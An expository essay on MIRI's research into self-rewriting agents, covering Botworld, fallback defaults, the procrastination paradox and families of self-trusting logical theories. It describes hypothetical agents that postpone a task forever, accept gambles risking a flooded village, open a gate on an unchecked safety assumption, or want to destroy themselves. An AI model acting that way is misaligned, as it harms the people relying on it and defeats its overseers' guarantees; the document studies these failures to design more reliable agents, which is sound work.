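Soares's example of a suitable environment is Botworld, a simulated world that he designed with Fallenstein. MIRI (2014) released the first version in April. Botworld is a grid of squares that changes in discrete steps, and its robots are part of the grid. Each robot has a frame, a processor, memory and an inventory of items. A player's score depends on the value of the items held by robots in that player's home square.

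At each step a robot can give one of seven commands, according to the source code, Soares's *Illiterate Botworld* (2014). It can move, lift an item, drop one, inspect another robot, destroy another robot, build a robot or pass. To build a robot, it chooses parts lying in its square and specifies what the new robot's memory will contain. This is how a parent installs a successor, and the code provides two ways for it to go wrong:

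- If another robot tries to use one of the same parts during the same step, the game interrupts the build and no new robot appears.
- If the program is too big for the memory register meant to hold it, the game leaves that register empty.

A parent can rule out an oversized program by comparing two numbers. It can rule out an interrupted build only if it knows what every other robot in the square is about to do. Otherwise, it needs the version of the proof that allows for failure.

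Soares turns a Botworld game into a causal graph. Each square has a node for each step and another for its half-updated state between steps, and each robot has a node for every instruction its processor runs. An agent that knows the rules well enough can then prove that it has complete control over its own program at the next step and over any robot it can build in its square.

In *Exploring Botworld*, a post that accompanied an update to the code, Soares describes Botworld as a tool for finding where formal models of agents fail. He and Fallenstein did not intend it as a training ground for clever robots. It is meant to have simple games and complex agents. It covers situations that older models handle clumsily, such as an agent reading another's source code or spreading itself over several machines.

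*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes an attempt to build the 2014 agent inside Botworld, with a computer checking every proof. The aim was a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot survives. Each generation could also raise the minimum utility it required.

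By January 2017 they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the agent works correctly. Much of the difficulty came from the size of the suggester's proofs. A proof about what a successor will do in Botworld has to include definitions of Botworld and the utility function, along with the logical machinery for trusting the successor. Their software slowed down disproportionately as the number of definitions grew, so they began work on a version that treated as many definitions as possible as axioms. They also had trouble with the seemingly simple step of having the agent run its suggester. The formal semantics for a program that runs another program it is given was still a research topic, so they had to splice the suggester's code into the agent's instead.

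Kumar and Fallenstein concluded that the project looked possible but would take more work than they had expected. They estimated about four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the programming language, theorem prover and other tools it relied on. Those figures are for a robot in a toy world whose rules its designers had written.

### "Do nothing" as a first fallback

The proof holds for any fallback policy, good or bad, so the designers have to choose one on other grounds. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing", at least to begin with. In Botworld this is the command to pass, which isn't always safe. If a robot without a shield passes while another robot in its square attacks, the attacker destroys it, though it could have escaped by moving to another square.

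"Do nothing" is also ambiguous for an agent that can rewrite itself. In the 2014 model, an action determines which program the agent will run next, so the designers have to specify which program it runs after doing nothing. It could keep its current program, leaving the gate alone for now and continuing to check proofs. But this makes it a Gödel machine, and it will struggle to prove that anything is at least as good as continuing.

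Alternatively, the default could be to shut down for good. Its value may be easy to calculate, because it involves no future reasoning. But the agent would shut down permanently the first time the suggester failed to find a proof. Continuing to run would be a departure from the default, so the agent would need to prove that continuing was at least as good as shutting down. The Löbian obstacle obstructs this proof if the agent wants to continue with the same theory.

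Participants at a later MIRI workshop called a closely related difficulty the "AI suicide problem". According to the workshop notes, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, most logical agents with a strict safety requirement want to destroy themselves because they can't prove that they will be safe in future. A default that lets the agent stay as it is avoids this, since the agent needs no proof to take its default, but it also makes the default hard to evaluate.

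A compromise is to hand over to a simple controller that uses no proofs, such as a fixed timetable for the gate. The agent still can't look for improvements after it falls back, but the reservoir isn't left unattended, and the agent can calculate the timetable's value.

The agent has to take a bad default whenever the search for a proof fails, and a bad default also lowers the standard that alternatives must meet. Suppose a flood is coming and the default, leaving the gate shut, is worth only 0.05. A suggester could propose opening the gate fully, which would save the dam but drown the village and is worth 0.1. The agent may accept, although a gentler setting would have been worth 0.8. It may also install a successor with a default worth 0.07 and a 20% chance of failure, since 0.8 × 0.07 is 0.056, which is still more than 0.05. When the default was worth 0.5, the agent had to reject a far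 better controller with the same failure rate.

If the default is the worst possible action, every action is provably at least as good, so the verifier accepts them all and the guarantee, though true, is useless.

Designers can improve on "do nothing" because a fallback policy may give a different default for each observation. For example, the gate might stay where it is in normal conditions and open halfway once the water passes four meters. But a better default is harder for a successor to match. If this policy were worth 0.55 instead of 0.5, the parent could no longer use the general proof to install the controller with a 10% chance of failure, whose guaranteed value was 0.54. A more elaborate policy may also be harder to evaluate, and the parent needs an upper bound on the policy's value before it can approve any successor.

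Even with a good default, "no worse" means no worse on average. The new controller's default could be worth 1 when the river is falling and 0.2 when it is rising. The average would still be 0.6, so the parent could install it, but half of successful installations could then end well below the old default's 0.5. By approving a 10% failure rate, the parent also accepts one chance in ten of a flooded village.

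This falls short of Goertzel's "almost certainly not destructive". Whether the agent may take such a gamble depends on the utility scale its designers choose. If a flooded village has utility 0 and doing nothing has utility 0.95, an action with a 10% chance of flooding the village has an expected utility of at most 0.9, and a sound verifier will reject it however good the other outcomes are. If doing nothing has utility 0.5 instead, the same verifier could accept an action with nearly a 50% chance of flooding the village.

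## Putting the task off forever, or never acting at all

An agent can obey its rule at every step and still never do its task. In endless postponement, the agent proves that waiting is as good as acting because a successor will act, and every successor reasons the same way. In permanent inaction, the default is to do nothing, and the agent never finds a proof that would let it do anything else. The two failures look the same from outside, but the postponing agent has proved something false, that the task will get done, while the inactive agent may have made no mistake.

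Under the 2014 proof about successors, a parent can build a successor only if it trusts the successor's theory. It would be convenient if both could use the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares use a button example to show what happens to an agent when they can.

### An agent and a button

The agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. Waiting leaves its program unchanged, so it faces the same choice at the next step.

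The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that waiting again still leads to a press. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later step is the same, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Their formal version uses the suggester and verifier of the 2014 model, with π for the agent's whole policy:

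- There is one possible observation, ô, so every step looks the same.
- There are two actions, 1 (press) and 0 (wait).
- The fallback policy is to press: π_fb(ô) = 1.
- Pressing has the highest possible value: EU(ô, 1) = 1.
- Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth: EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, π(ô)).

Pressing is the default here, so the agent needs a proof in order to wait. The target theorem for waiting is EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, 1). Suppose the agent's theory T includes full trust in T itself. Then T proves the theorem as follows:

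1. At the next step, either the verifier will have checked a proof that the agent's action is at least as good as pressing, or the agent will press. So either □_T(EU(ô, π(ô)) ≥ EU(ô, 1)), or π(ô) = 1.
2. In the first case, trust in T removes the box, which leaves EU(ô, π(ô)) ≥ EU(ô, 1).
3. In the second case, the two sides are equal.
4. Either way, EU(ô, π(ô)) ≥ EU(ô, 1).
5. Waiting is worth EU(ô, π(ô)), so EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, 1).

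If the suggester proposes waiting and supplies this proof, the verifier accepts it. The suggester is deterministic and sees the same observation every time, so it offers the same proof at every step. The agent therefore never falls back on the default, which would have done the task at once.

The rule permits this delay but doesn't require it. An agent whose suggester always returned an error would press the button immediately. But a hostile suggester could keep the agent waiting forever using only valid proofs, an outcome the verifier should prevent.

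The last item in the list above is also circular. If the agent always waits, then π(ô) = 0, and the equation becomes EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which any number satisfies. The designers surely intend a button that nobody ever presses to be worth 0, but they would have to add that value themselves because the equation doesn't give it.

### Why an agent that uses ZFC presses the button

An agent that doesn't trust its own theory cannot take step 2. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this is an advantage here. An agent using ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it takes its default action, which is to press the button. They call the Löbian obstacle "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

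The derivation fails, but ZFC might still have another proof. A short argument rules this out if we add two assumptions to the model. The first is that a button nobody ever presses is worth 0. The second, an idealization, is that the suggester proposes waiting whenever ZFC proves that waiting is good enough. Let Later be the sentence "if the agent waits now, it will press the button at some later step". Waiting is worth 1 if Later is true and 0 if it is false, so the agent waits exactly when ZFC proves Later.

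- If ZFC proves Later, the agent waits at every step and never presses, so Later is false.
- If ZFC does not prove Later, the agent presses at the first opportunity. Had it waited one step, it would have pressed at the next, so Later is true.

Later is therefore true exactly when ZFC does not prove it. Gödel used a sentence of this kind to prove his first incompleteness theorem. If ZFC proved Later, it would also prove that it proves Later, and hence that the agent never presses, which contradicts Later. So if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Later, and the agent presses. Waiting one step would have done no harm, but only because the agent can't prove this.

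A real suggester has to stop searching at some proof length. ZFC can then prove Later by going through the whole search and confirming that it fails. That proof is too long for the suggester to find, so the agent still presses.

The same sentence shows that a single trust axiom can make a theory inconsistent. From the agent's program, T proves □Later → ¬Later. If we add the trust axiom □Later → Later, T proves that Later is not provable. T then proves that the agent presses, which makes Later true, so T has proved Later. T can also prove that Later is provable, which contradicts its earlier conclusion.

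The paradox is still interesting even though an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that waiting is fine, because the five-step derivation never uses a contradiction. It uses only trust in the agent at the next step, and a theory can have that kind of trust and remain consistent if the successor uses a slightly different theory.

### The Procrastination Theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already found a way to do this in their 2013 paper, which gives an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves every instance of the reflection schema for the next. A parent that uses T₀ can build a successor that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₂, and so on without end. The theories are consistent if ZFC is, but Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are not sound.

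No cleverer choice of theories would have helped. In a short note of 2013, *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem:

If T₀, T₁, T₂, … is an infinite sequence of theories that extend PA, and each proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of arithmetic contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2, …. A nonstandard model also contains further "numbers", each larger than every ordinary one. A theory with only nonstandard models must have an axiom that is false for the ordinary numbers, because otherwise those numbers would be a model of it too.

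To see why the theorem holds, imagine one agent for each step. Agent n uses T_n, and it waits if T_n proves that some agent after it will press the button. Otherwise it presses. T_n can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that no agent after agent n presses.
2. Then agent n + 1 doesn't press. By its program, this means that T_{n+1} proves that some agent after agent n + 1 presses.
3. T_n trusts T_{n+1}, so some agent after agent n + 1 does press.
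4. This contradicts line 1. So some agent after agent n presses.

T_n therefore proves that a later agent will press, and agent n waits. The argument works for every n, so no agent ever presses, and each theory has proved something false about the later agents.

The sketch assumes that a program can list the axioms of each theory in the sequence, so that arithmetic can express what the agents do. An agent that has to write its successor's program needs this anyway. A later agent cannot discover something that breaks the pattern, because no agent in the chain can prove anything that the first could not. If T_{n+1} proves a sentence, T_n can verify that the proof exists and, by trust, prove the same sentence.

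Such theories can be consistent, odd as that may seem. T₀ proves that some agent presses. It also proves, for each agent one could name, that the agent doesn't press, since each case needs only a check that the agent has its proof. But a formal proof has finitely many lines, so it can rule out only finitely many agents one by one, which never contradicts the claim that some agent presses.

Nonstandard models arise in the same way. We can extend PA with a new symbol c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. As with the numbers κ₁, κ₂, … in Weaver's system, any finite selection of these axioms is true of some ordinary number c, so the extended theory is consistent. It therefore has a model, in which c exceeds every ordinary number. Each nonstandard number has one just before it and one just after it, so the nonstandard numbers lie in chains with no first or last member. In a model of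 T₀, the agent that presses the button has a nonstandard number, so the press does occur within the model, but at a step that counting up from 0 never reaches.

The proof resembles Yablo's paradox, an infinite sequence of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are false. If one sentence were true, all the later ones would be false. The next sentence would then be false, but it would also be true, because every sentence after it would be false. So no sentence can be true. But if all of them are false, each is true, because all the sentences after it are false. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies Yablo's sequence to an infinite series of languages, each of which can describe truth in the languages further down the series. The resulting theory proves each sentence in the sequence false, and someone reasoning outside the theory can conclude from this that each is true. A change suggested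 in the discussion of that post makes a theory of this type consistent if ZFC is, but does not make it sound.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* attributes the delay to the agent's trust in its future self. An agent that uses Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence believes that its future self will meet the goal, so it is willing to leave the goal until later, and it will be just as willing at every later step.

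### Certain that someone will press

Löb's theorem is about proofs, so one might hope that an agent that reasons with probabilities would avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the paradox. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a probabilistic logic in which a function P assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P itself. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. P's information about its own values can therefore be as precise as desired, but not exact.

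Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the paradox returns. Let Q(n) be the statement that some agent after agent n presses the button, and suppose agent n presses it unless P(Q(n)) = 1. Now suppose P(Q(n)) < 1 for some n.

1. If some agent after agent n + 1 presses, then some agent after agent n presses. So P(Q(n + 1)) is no greater than P(Q(n)), and is also less than 1.
2. P knows its own values closely enough to be certain of this.
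3. An agent presses when P is less than certain of a later press. P is therefore certain that agent n + 1 presses.
4. This makes Q(n) certain, which contradicts the supposition.

So P(Q(n)) = 1 for every n. Every agent is certain that a later one will press, and none of them does. P avoids contradiction because it never assigns probability 1 to the claim that one of its values is exactly 1. It does assign probability 1 to P(Q(n)) being above any given number less than 1, such as 0.999, but this still allows for a later agent that is slightly less than certain and presses.

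The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* cites Fallenstein's work as evidence against the suspicion that these difficulties are artifacts of formal logic. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, it was still unknown whether the logic studied in that work overcame the Löbian obstacle, so it may have had no compensating benefit.

Reflective oracles, which researchers derived from this logic, fail in a similar way. A reflective oracle O answers questions about the output of randomized programs, including programs that consult O. O(M, p) returns 0 if program M outputs 0 with probability greater than p, and 1 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, or one at random. This freedom lets it answer questions about itself without contradiction.

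Let A_i be the program of agent i, which outputs 1 if the agent presses. Let B_i output 1 if agent i or any later agent presses. Two equations define them:

A_i = 1 − O(B_{i+1}, 0)

B_i = protect(A_i ∨ B_{i+1})

The first equation requires agent i to press if there is any chance that no later agent will. If a later agent is certain to press, the probability that B_{i+1} outputs 0 is 0, and agent i may either press or not. In the second equation, "protect" queries the oracle to produce a random bit with the right probability, because running B_{i+1} directly would require running B_{i+2}, and so on without end.

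Suppose B_i is not certain to output 1. Then neither is B_{i+1}, because B_i outputs 1 whenever B_{i+1} does. Agent i must therefore press, which makes B_i certain to output 1 and contradicts the assumption. So every B_i outputs 1 with certainty. This places no constraint on the agents, so the oracle may have every A_i output 0, in which case every B_i indicates a press although no agent ever presses.

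The second equation, like the value of waiting in the 2014 model, does not determine a unique value. If every A_i is 0, it reduces to B_i = B_{i+1}, which holds whether the B_i are all 0 or all 1. In Christiano's logic, however, Q(n) refers directly to the existence of a later press, so a circular definition cannot be the whole explanation.

### Permanent inaction

An agent that never finds a proof follows its default forever. The agent proves nothing false, so all the harm comes from the default. A time limit on the search wouldn't help, because the agent would take its default sooner.

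Under the "∅ or G" rule, an agent can also find proofs and still never achieve its goal. Let G be "someone presses the button" and let ∅ be "the button stays unpressed". One of the two must hold whatever the agent does. The agent can prove this in one line, without trusting its successors, so the rule allows it to wait forever or to build an endless line of successors that wait. Unlike the postponing agent, it never concludes that someone will press the button, since the theorem it proves is true but doesn't guarantee a press.

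For a rule that compares an action with the default, the result depends on what the default is. Suppose the button agent's default is to wait, and it may press only after proving that pressing is strictly better, as a Gödel machine must. Pressing is worth 1, so the agent needs a proof that waiting is worth less than 1, which means a proof of ¬Later. With the same idealized suggester as before:

- If ZFC proves ¬Later, the agent presses. It would also have pressed at the next step if it had waited, so Later is true.
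- If ZFC does not prove ¬Later, the agent never presses, so ¬Later is true.

With waiting as the default, ¬Later is true exactly when ZFC does not prove it. If ZFC is consistent, it has no proof of ¬Later, so the agent never presses. Waiting is worse than pressing, but the agent cannot prove it. When pressing was the default, an unprovable truth instead kept the agent from waiting.

Making the task itself the default solves the problem for the button task, but a designer who can write "press the button" into the fallback policy hardly needs the rest of the agent. For tasks that justify building such an agent, the default will usually be some form of waiting, like the "do nothing" of Fallenstein and Soares. With such a default, the Löbian obstacle does not keep the agent from putting off the task forever.

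### Requiring a real improvement

The derivation for the button shows only that waiting is as good as pressing. One possible fix is therefore to require a proof that an action is strictly better than the default (> instead of ≥). The MIRI papers do not appear to examine this change for the button, but its effect is easy to calculate.

If pressing the button is the default and is worth 1, the agent may wait only after proving that waiting is worth more than 1. Its theory also proves that no value exceeds 1, so if the theory is consistent, the agent cannot find such a proof and presses. This holds even for the unsound theories of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A theory that proves its own soundness, however, is inconsistent and so proves every statement, including that waiting is worth more than 1. The stricter rule therefore does not fix the original 2014 version.

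For an agent that uses ZFC, with the idealized suggester, the four combinations are:

| Default | Comparison | What the agent must prove to leave its default | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | At least as good | Waiting is worth at least 1 | Presses |
| Press | Better | Waiting is worth more than 1 | Presses |
| Wait | At least as good | Waiting is worth at most 1 | Presses if the suggester proposes it |
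| Wait | Better | Waiting is worth less than 1 | Never presses |

In the third row the proof is trivial, because everything is worth at most 1. The stricter comparison therefore prevents postponement when the default is to act, but when the default is to wait, the agent never acts.

It also makes successors harder to approve. In the 2014 proof, the parent can show only that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own default. The parent can therefore prove that building the successor is strictly better than the old default only if the successor's guaranteed value is strictly higher than the old default's.

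Suppose the sluice-gate agent's default is worth 0.5. It considers a successor with the same default and a much faster suggester, and the installation cannot fail, so installing the successor guarantees a value of 0.5. The agent may install it if the rule requires a guaranteed value at least equal to the default's (≥), but not if the rule requires a strictly greater one (>), even if the faster suggester would raise the result to 0.7. If the successor's default were worth 0.51, either rule would allow the installation.

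An exact copy never qualifies on these grounds, so agents can no longer tile by passing on their current design. Each generation has to find a better default than the last. If the default must be one of ten fixed gate settings whose values don't change, it can improve at most nine times, after which the general proof can't justify any more successors. The improvements could go on forever if the defaults were worth 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, but someone would have to keep finding better defaults, and each gain would have to be large enough to outweigh any risk from installing the successor.

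Another limitation of the stricter rule is that it stops postponement only when waiting brings no gain. Suppose pressing the button is worth 0.5 at step 0, 0.75 at step 1, 0.875 at step 2 and so on, while never pressing it is worth 0. There is no best time to press, but pressing at any step is better than never pressing. The default is still to press. An agent that trusts its successor can prove that waiting is worth at least the next step's value, because the successor will either press or do something better. That is strictly more than pressing now, so the rule lets every agent wait. If they all do, the button is never pressed and they get 0.

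Delay can look strictly better without any proofs about successors. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a game for an agent that maximizes expected value one decision at a time. The agent starts with $2 and can quit or flip a coin. Heads multiplies its winnings by a factor greater than 2. Tails on turn k wipes them out and costs it k dollars. With a factor of 3, the first three choices are:

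| Turn | Value of quitting | Average value of one more flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | ½ × $6 − ½ × $1 = $2.50 |
| 2 | $6 | ½ × $18 − ½ × $2 = $8 |
| 3 | $18 | ½ × $54 − ½ × $3 = $25.50 |

Flipping remains better than quitting on every later turn, so the agent never quits. Tails is bound to come up eventually, on average at turn 2, so the agent can expect to lose $2 when it could have quit at the start with $2. A utility scale from 0 to 1 would rule out these payoffs, which grow without limit. But the growing button's payoffs stay within that scale, so bounding utility does not by itself prevent endless delay.

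### Does it matter outside infinite puzzles?

Many readers find the paradox hard to take seriously because it needs an endless line of agents. The agents' reasoning is like a proof by induction with no base case. Each agent shows that the button will be pressed if the next agent's reasoning is right, but none shows it without relying on the next. The paradox disappears if the line ends. If the button stops working after step 100, the agent at step 100 knows it can't rely on a later agent, so it presses the button. Similarly, if each agent may trust only a successor with a weaker theory, and the theories run out after seven steps, the task can be put off at most seven times.

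The paradox also arises only if waiting carries no risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that the agent breaks down before it can act again. Waiting is then worth at most 0.99, so the agent can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing, and it presses at once. With the growing button, the agent also presses eventually. It might still wait at step 0, since 0.99 × 0.75 is more than 0.5, but the gains from waiting shrink while the risk stays the same. An agent that values an early press more than a late one has a similar reason to act.

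These points show that a real machine is unlikely to put off pressing a button forever, but they are less reassuring about the reasoning behind the delay. A person sees immediately that someone has to press the button, even if the line of agents is endless, so a formal system that doesn't reach this conclusion has not captured how people reason. MIRI's researchers wanted the system to capture this reasoning before they relied on it elsewhere. They also hoped for tiling with no planned last generation. A countdown would supply the missing base case, but it would also limit self-improvement.

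Unsoundness is a more practical worry. An agent that uses the theories of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff delays while believing that the button will be pressed, and it may act on that belief. At the reservoir, an agent that had "proved" that a successor would open the gate before the spring flood might see no reason to warn the village.

Deferring a safety check can leave it undone even without an infinite sequence of agents, when there is only one agent and one decision. The workshop behind *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* discussed an agent that faces a hard calculation and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take some action. The agent knows that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so doing the same would save time. A commenter objected to allowing this, giving a case in which a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to open the sluice gate fully. The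 agent knows that it takes only safe actions, concludes that opening the gate must be safe, and opens it. The prediction comes true, as it would have for any other action the predictor had named, but nobody has checked whether opening the gate is safe.

The commenter concluded that for every decision, some particular version of the agent must have done the checking. The notes then narrowed the problem to a copy that decided on its own, or at least a chain of copies ending with one that did. This requirement excludes both the predictor's circle and the endless line of agents at the button, but still lets an agent rely on work that another agent has done.

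## Attempts to keep trust without endless delay (2013 to 2016)

A parent that cannot trust its successor's theory may be unable to build the successor, but a parent that trusts the theory completely may leave every task to the successor. Researchers at MIRI looked for intermediate forms of trust. Their constructions limit the number of successors, the number of steps for which the trust holds, or the kind of sentence it covers. Each limit also affects what an agent can prove about its default.

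### Seven rewrites

The simplest construction uses a sequence of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the reflection schema for Tₙ. A parent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, and the 2014 proof about successors applies unchanged, including the comparison between the old default and the new one. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent starting at T₇ can justify only seven rewrites this way.

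The last agent uses plain ZFC and is back at the Löbian obstacle.

If a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, all these theories are consistent and what they prove about numbers is true. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove it exists. Set theorists often assume that one exists, and this assumption is also the usual way to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

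Designers could start at level one million instead, or even above all the finite levels. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman extended sequences of this kind into the infinite, as Fallenstein and Kumar recount in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). An agent at the first infinite level can trust a successor at any finite level, so nobody has to fix the number of rewrites in advance. But it must pick a finite level for its first successor, and each later successor must have a lower level, as before. Every chain of successors still ends, because even infinite levels of this kind cannot decrease forever.

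### An endless sequence that proves too much

In an endless chain, each theory has to trust the next. The obvious definition makes Tₙ consist of PA and the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁. This is circular, because there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof, mostly by Will Sawin, that such a definition still picks out exactly one sequence.

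A sequence of inconsistent theories fits the definition. If Tₙ₊₁ proves every sentence, then adding "whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true" to PA gives a theory that also proves every sentence. Since only one sequence fits, all the theories are inconsistent.

We can reach the same conclusion from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let D be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent".

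1. Suppose D is true, and let Tₙ be a consistent theory in the sequence.
2. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. It therefore proves D.
3. Tₙ is consistent, contains PA and proves D, so PA + D is consistent.
4. PA can verify lines 2 and 3, so PA + D proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, PA + D is inconsistent, which means that PA proves D false. What PA proves is true, so no theory in the sequence is consistent.

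Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 sequence avoids this by attaching a condition to the trust. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Their Tₙ is PA plus, for each sentence φ,

ψ(n) → (□φ → φ),

where the box stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁. If ZFC is consistent, PA can confirm ψ(n) for any particular n by examining that one number, so each Tₙ has the whole reflection schema for the next theory. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because it would then have proved ZFC consistent. So PA can no longer verify line 2 for an arbitrary n, and the argument fails.

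This sequence allows any number of successors, but by the Procrastination Theorem its theories can't be sound. The comparison with the default then loses its value, because every agent in an endless chain can have a valid proof that waiting is as good as pressing the button.

### Trust for κ more steps

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets a parent and its successor use the same theory. The parent proves "∅ or G" only for the next κ steps, where κ is a number the theory doesn't specify. The method is named after polymorphic code in programming, which works for many types of data, because one proof works for every value of κ.

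In a simple version, T_κ is PA with the extra symbol κ and a weakened reflection schema. For every formula φ and every number b,

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(b, κ), then φ(b, κ − 1).

The agent can trust its theory's proofs, but each time it does so it loses one step.

Return to the puzzle with two registers. Let Safe(b, k) mean that if an agent takes action b, the registers will be either untouched or correct after each of the next k steps. Each agent may take b only if T_κ proves Safe(b, κ). A parent that wants to build a successor with the same rule can reason as follows:

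1. Building the successor takes one step and leaves the registers untouched.
2. By its program, the successor takes an action b only if T_κ proves Safe(b, κ).
3. Suppose κ > 0. By the weakened schema, Safe(b, κ − 1) is true of any action b that the successor takes.
4. If the successor takes no action, the registers stay untouched.
5. In both cases, the registers are untouched or correct for one step and then for κ − 1 more, which makes κ steps.
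6. If κ = 0, there are no steps to consider.
7. Therefore Safe(build, κ).

The successor can approve its own successor by the same proof, so the chain of successors can be any length. The proof loses one step at line 3 and regains it at line 1, because building the successor uses up a step that the parent can check directly.

T_κ is also sound, in the sense that its axioms are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the added axioms require nothing. If they are true when κ is 5, then anything T_κ proves about κ is true of 5, which is what the axioms require when κ is 6. By induction, they are true for every value.

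A proof of Safe(build, κ) therefore covers every number of steps. The designers, who believe PA, can conclude that the registers will never hold a wrong pair, but the agent can't. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because the schema would then let it prove that its own theory is consistent.

This also protects the agent from endless delay. If it may wait only after proving that someone will press the button within κ steps, the proof must hold even when κ is 0, which leaves no time for anyone to press it. But the same requirement prevents the parent from relying on its successor to get something done. The parent can conclude from its successor's proof that the successor will press the button by step 100 only if κ is greater than 0.

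The rule does not compare the action with the default, and adding a comparison is awkward. If the agent had to prove that its action earns at least as much as its default over the next κ steps, for any κ, the action's total earnings could never fall behind the default's. This requirement would rule out closing the reservoir for a week of repairs, because the reservoir does worse during that week, even if it then works much better for fifty years.

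*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, which calls the method by its later name, model polymorphism, also points out that the agent trusts an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. The agent therefore can't save time by imitating a copy, because the copy's proof covers one step too few. Similarly, most of the designs discussed at the workshop could not use a result from the agent's own notebook, since "I proved φ last week" doesn't let them conclude φ.

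Agents that use an infinite sequence of theories have the opposite problem. They can trust their successors, which use a later theory, but not themselves as they are, so they have to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code, even if nothing needs changing. A model-polymorphic agent can stay as it is. Yudkowsky objected that it trusts its future self only because that self is in the future, so the passing of time takes the place of a rewrite.

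### An endless sequence of true theories

Christiano and Fallenstein kept the condition ψ(n) but asked for less trust. Their Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom,

ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁),

where Con(Tₙ₊₁) says that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ proves that the next theory is consistent, without end. Fallenstein shows in two stages that none of the theories contains a contradiction. The first stage takes place inside ZFC.

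1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so ψ(n) is false.
2. PA can check that ψ(n) is false, which makes the added axiom of Tₙ empty. So Tₙ proves exactly what PA proves.
3. Since n is the smallest such number, ψ(n − 1) is true. So Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA + Con(PA), the theory before it to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on back to T₀.
4. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. So if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

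The second stage steps outside ZFC.

5. Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so ZFC proves that T₀ is inconsistent.
6. By line 4, ZFC then proves its own consistency, so ZFC is inconsistent.
7. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, so is T₀.
8. If a later theory Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that it is consistent and that it isn't, and would be inconsistent too. Going back step by step, so would T₀. So all the theories are consistent.

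The sequence is like a countdown that would end at the first contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC has no contradiction, the countdown never ends, but PA cannot prove that it never ends.

Each Tₙ is sound because it adds to PA only the true statement that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The Procrastination Theorem does not apply because it concerns theories that prove the next one sound, and these prove only that the next one is consistent.

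Consistency is still enough to justify trusting proofs of one useful kind of sentence, called Π₁. A Π₁ sentence has the form "every number passes this test", where a finite calculation settles each case. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves such a sentence, but the number 17 fails the test. The calculation for 17 would give Tₙ₊₁ a proof that 17 fails, so Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can also prove that any Π₁ sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true.

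"The AI does not destroy the world" has this form if the world runs by computable rules, because a finite calculation can check each moment. The same is true of "the registers are untouched or correct after every step". "Someone will press the button" does not have this form. If it is false, no finite calculation can find a counterexample, because someone might still press the button after the last step checked. The sequence therefore supports an endless chain of agents that trust one another to avoid harm, but not to finish a task at some unspecified time.

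Each theory is slightly weaker than the one before it, since Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, which Tₙ₊₁ itself cannot prove. Fallenstein shows that this loss is limited, because from some point on all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, one standard measure of a theory's strength.

### Making the comparison with the default trustworthy

Fallenstein and Soares wanted to use the sound sequence for agents that compare an action with a default. The two expected utilities compared in the 2014 target theorem may depend on the whole future, so a finite calculation may not be enough to show that a false comparison is false. They therefore discounted the future.

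Let uₜ be the utility, from 0 to 1, that the agent expects t steps from now if it takes the proposed action, and let dₜ be the same for its default. Each step has a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The discounted target theorem is

Σ γₜuₜ ≥ Σ γₜdₜ,

with both sums running over all future steps. This is still a statement about two infinite sums, so Fallenstein and Soares replace it with one about finite sums. For all whole numbers M and N,

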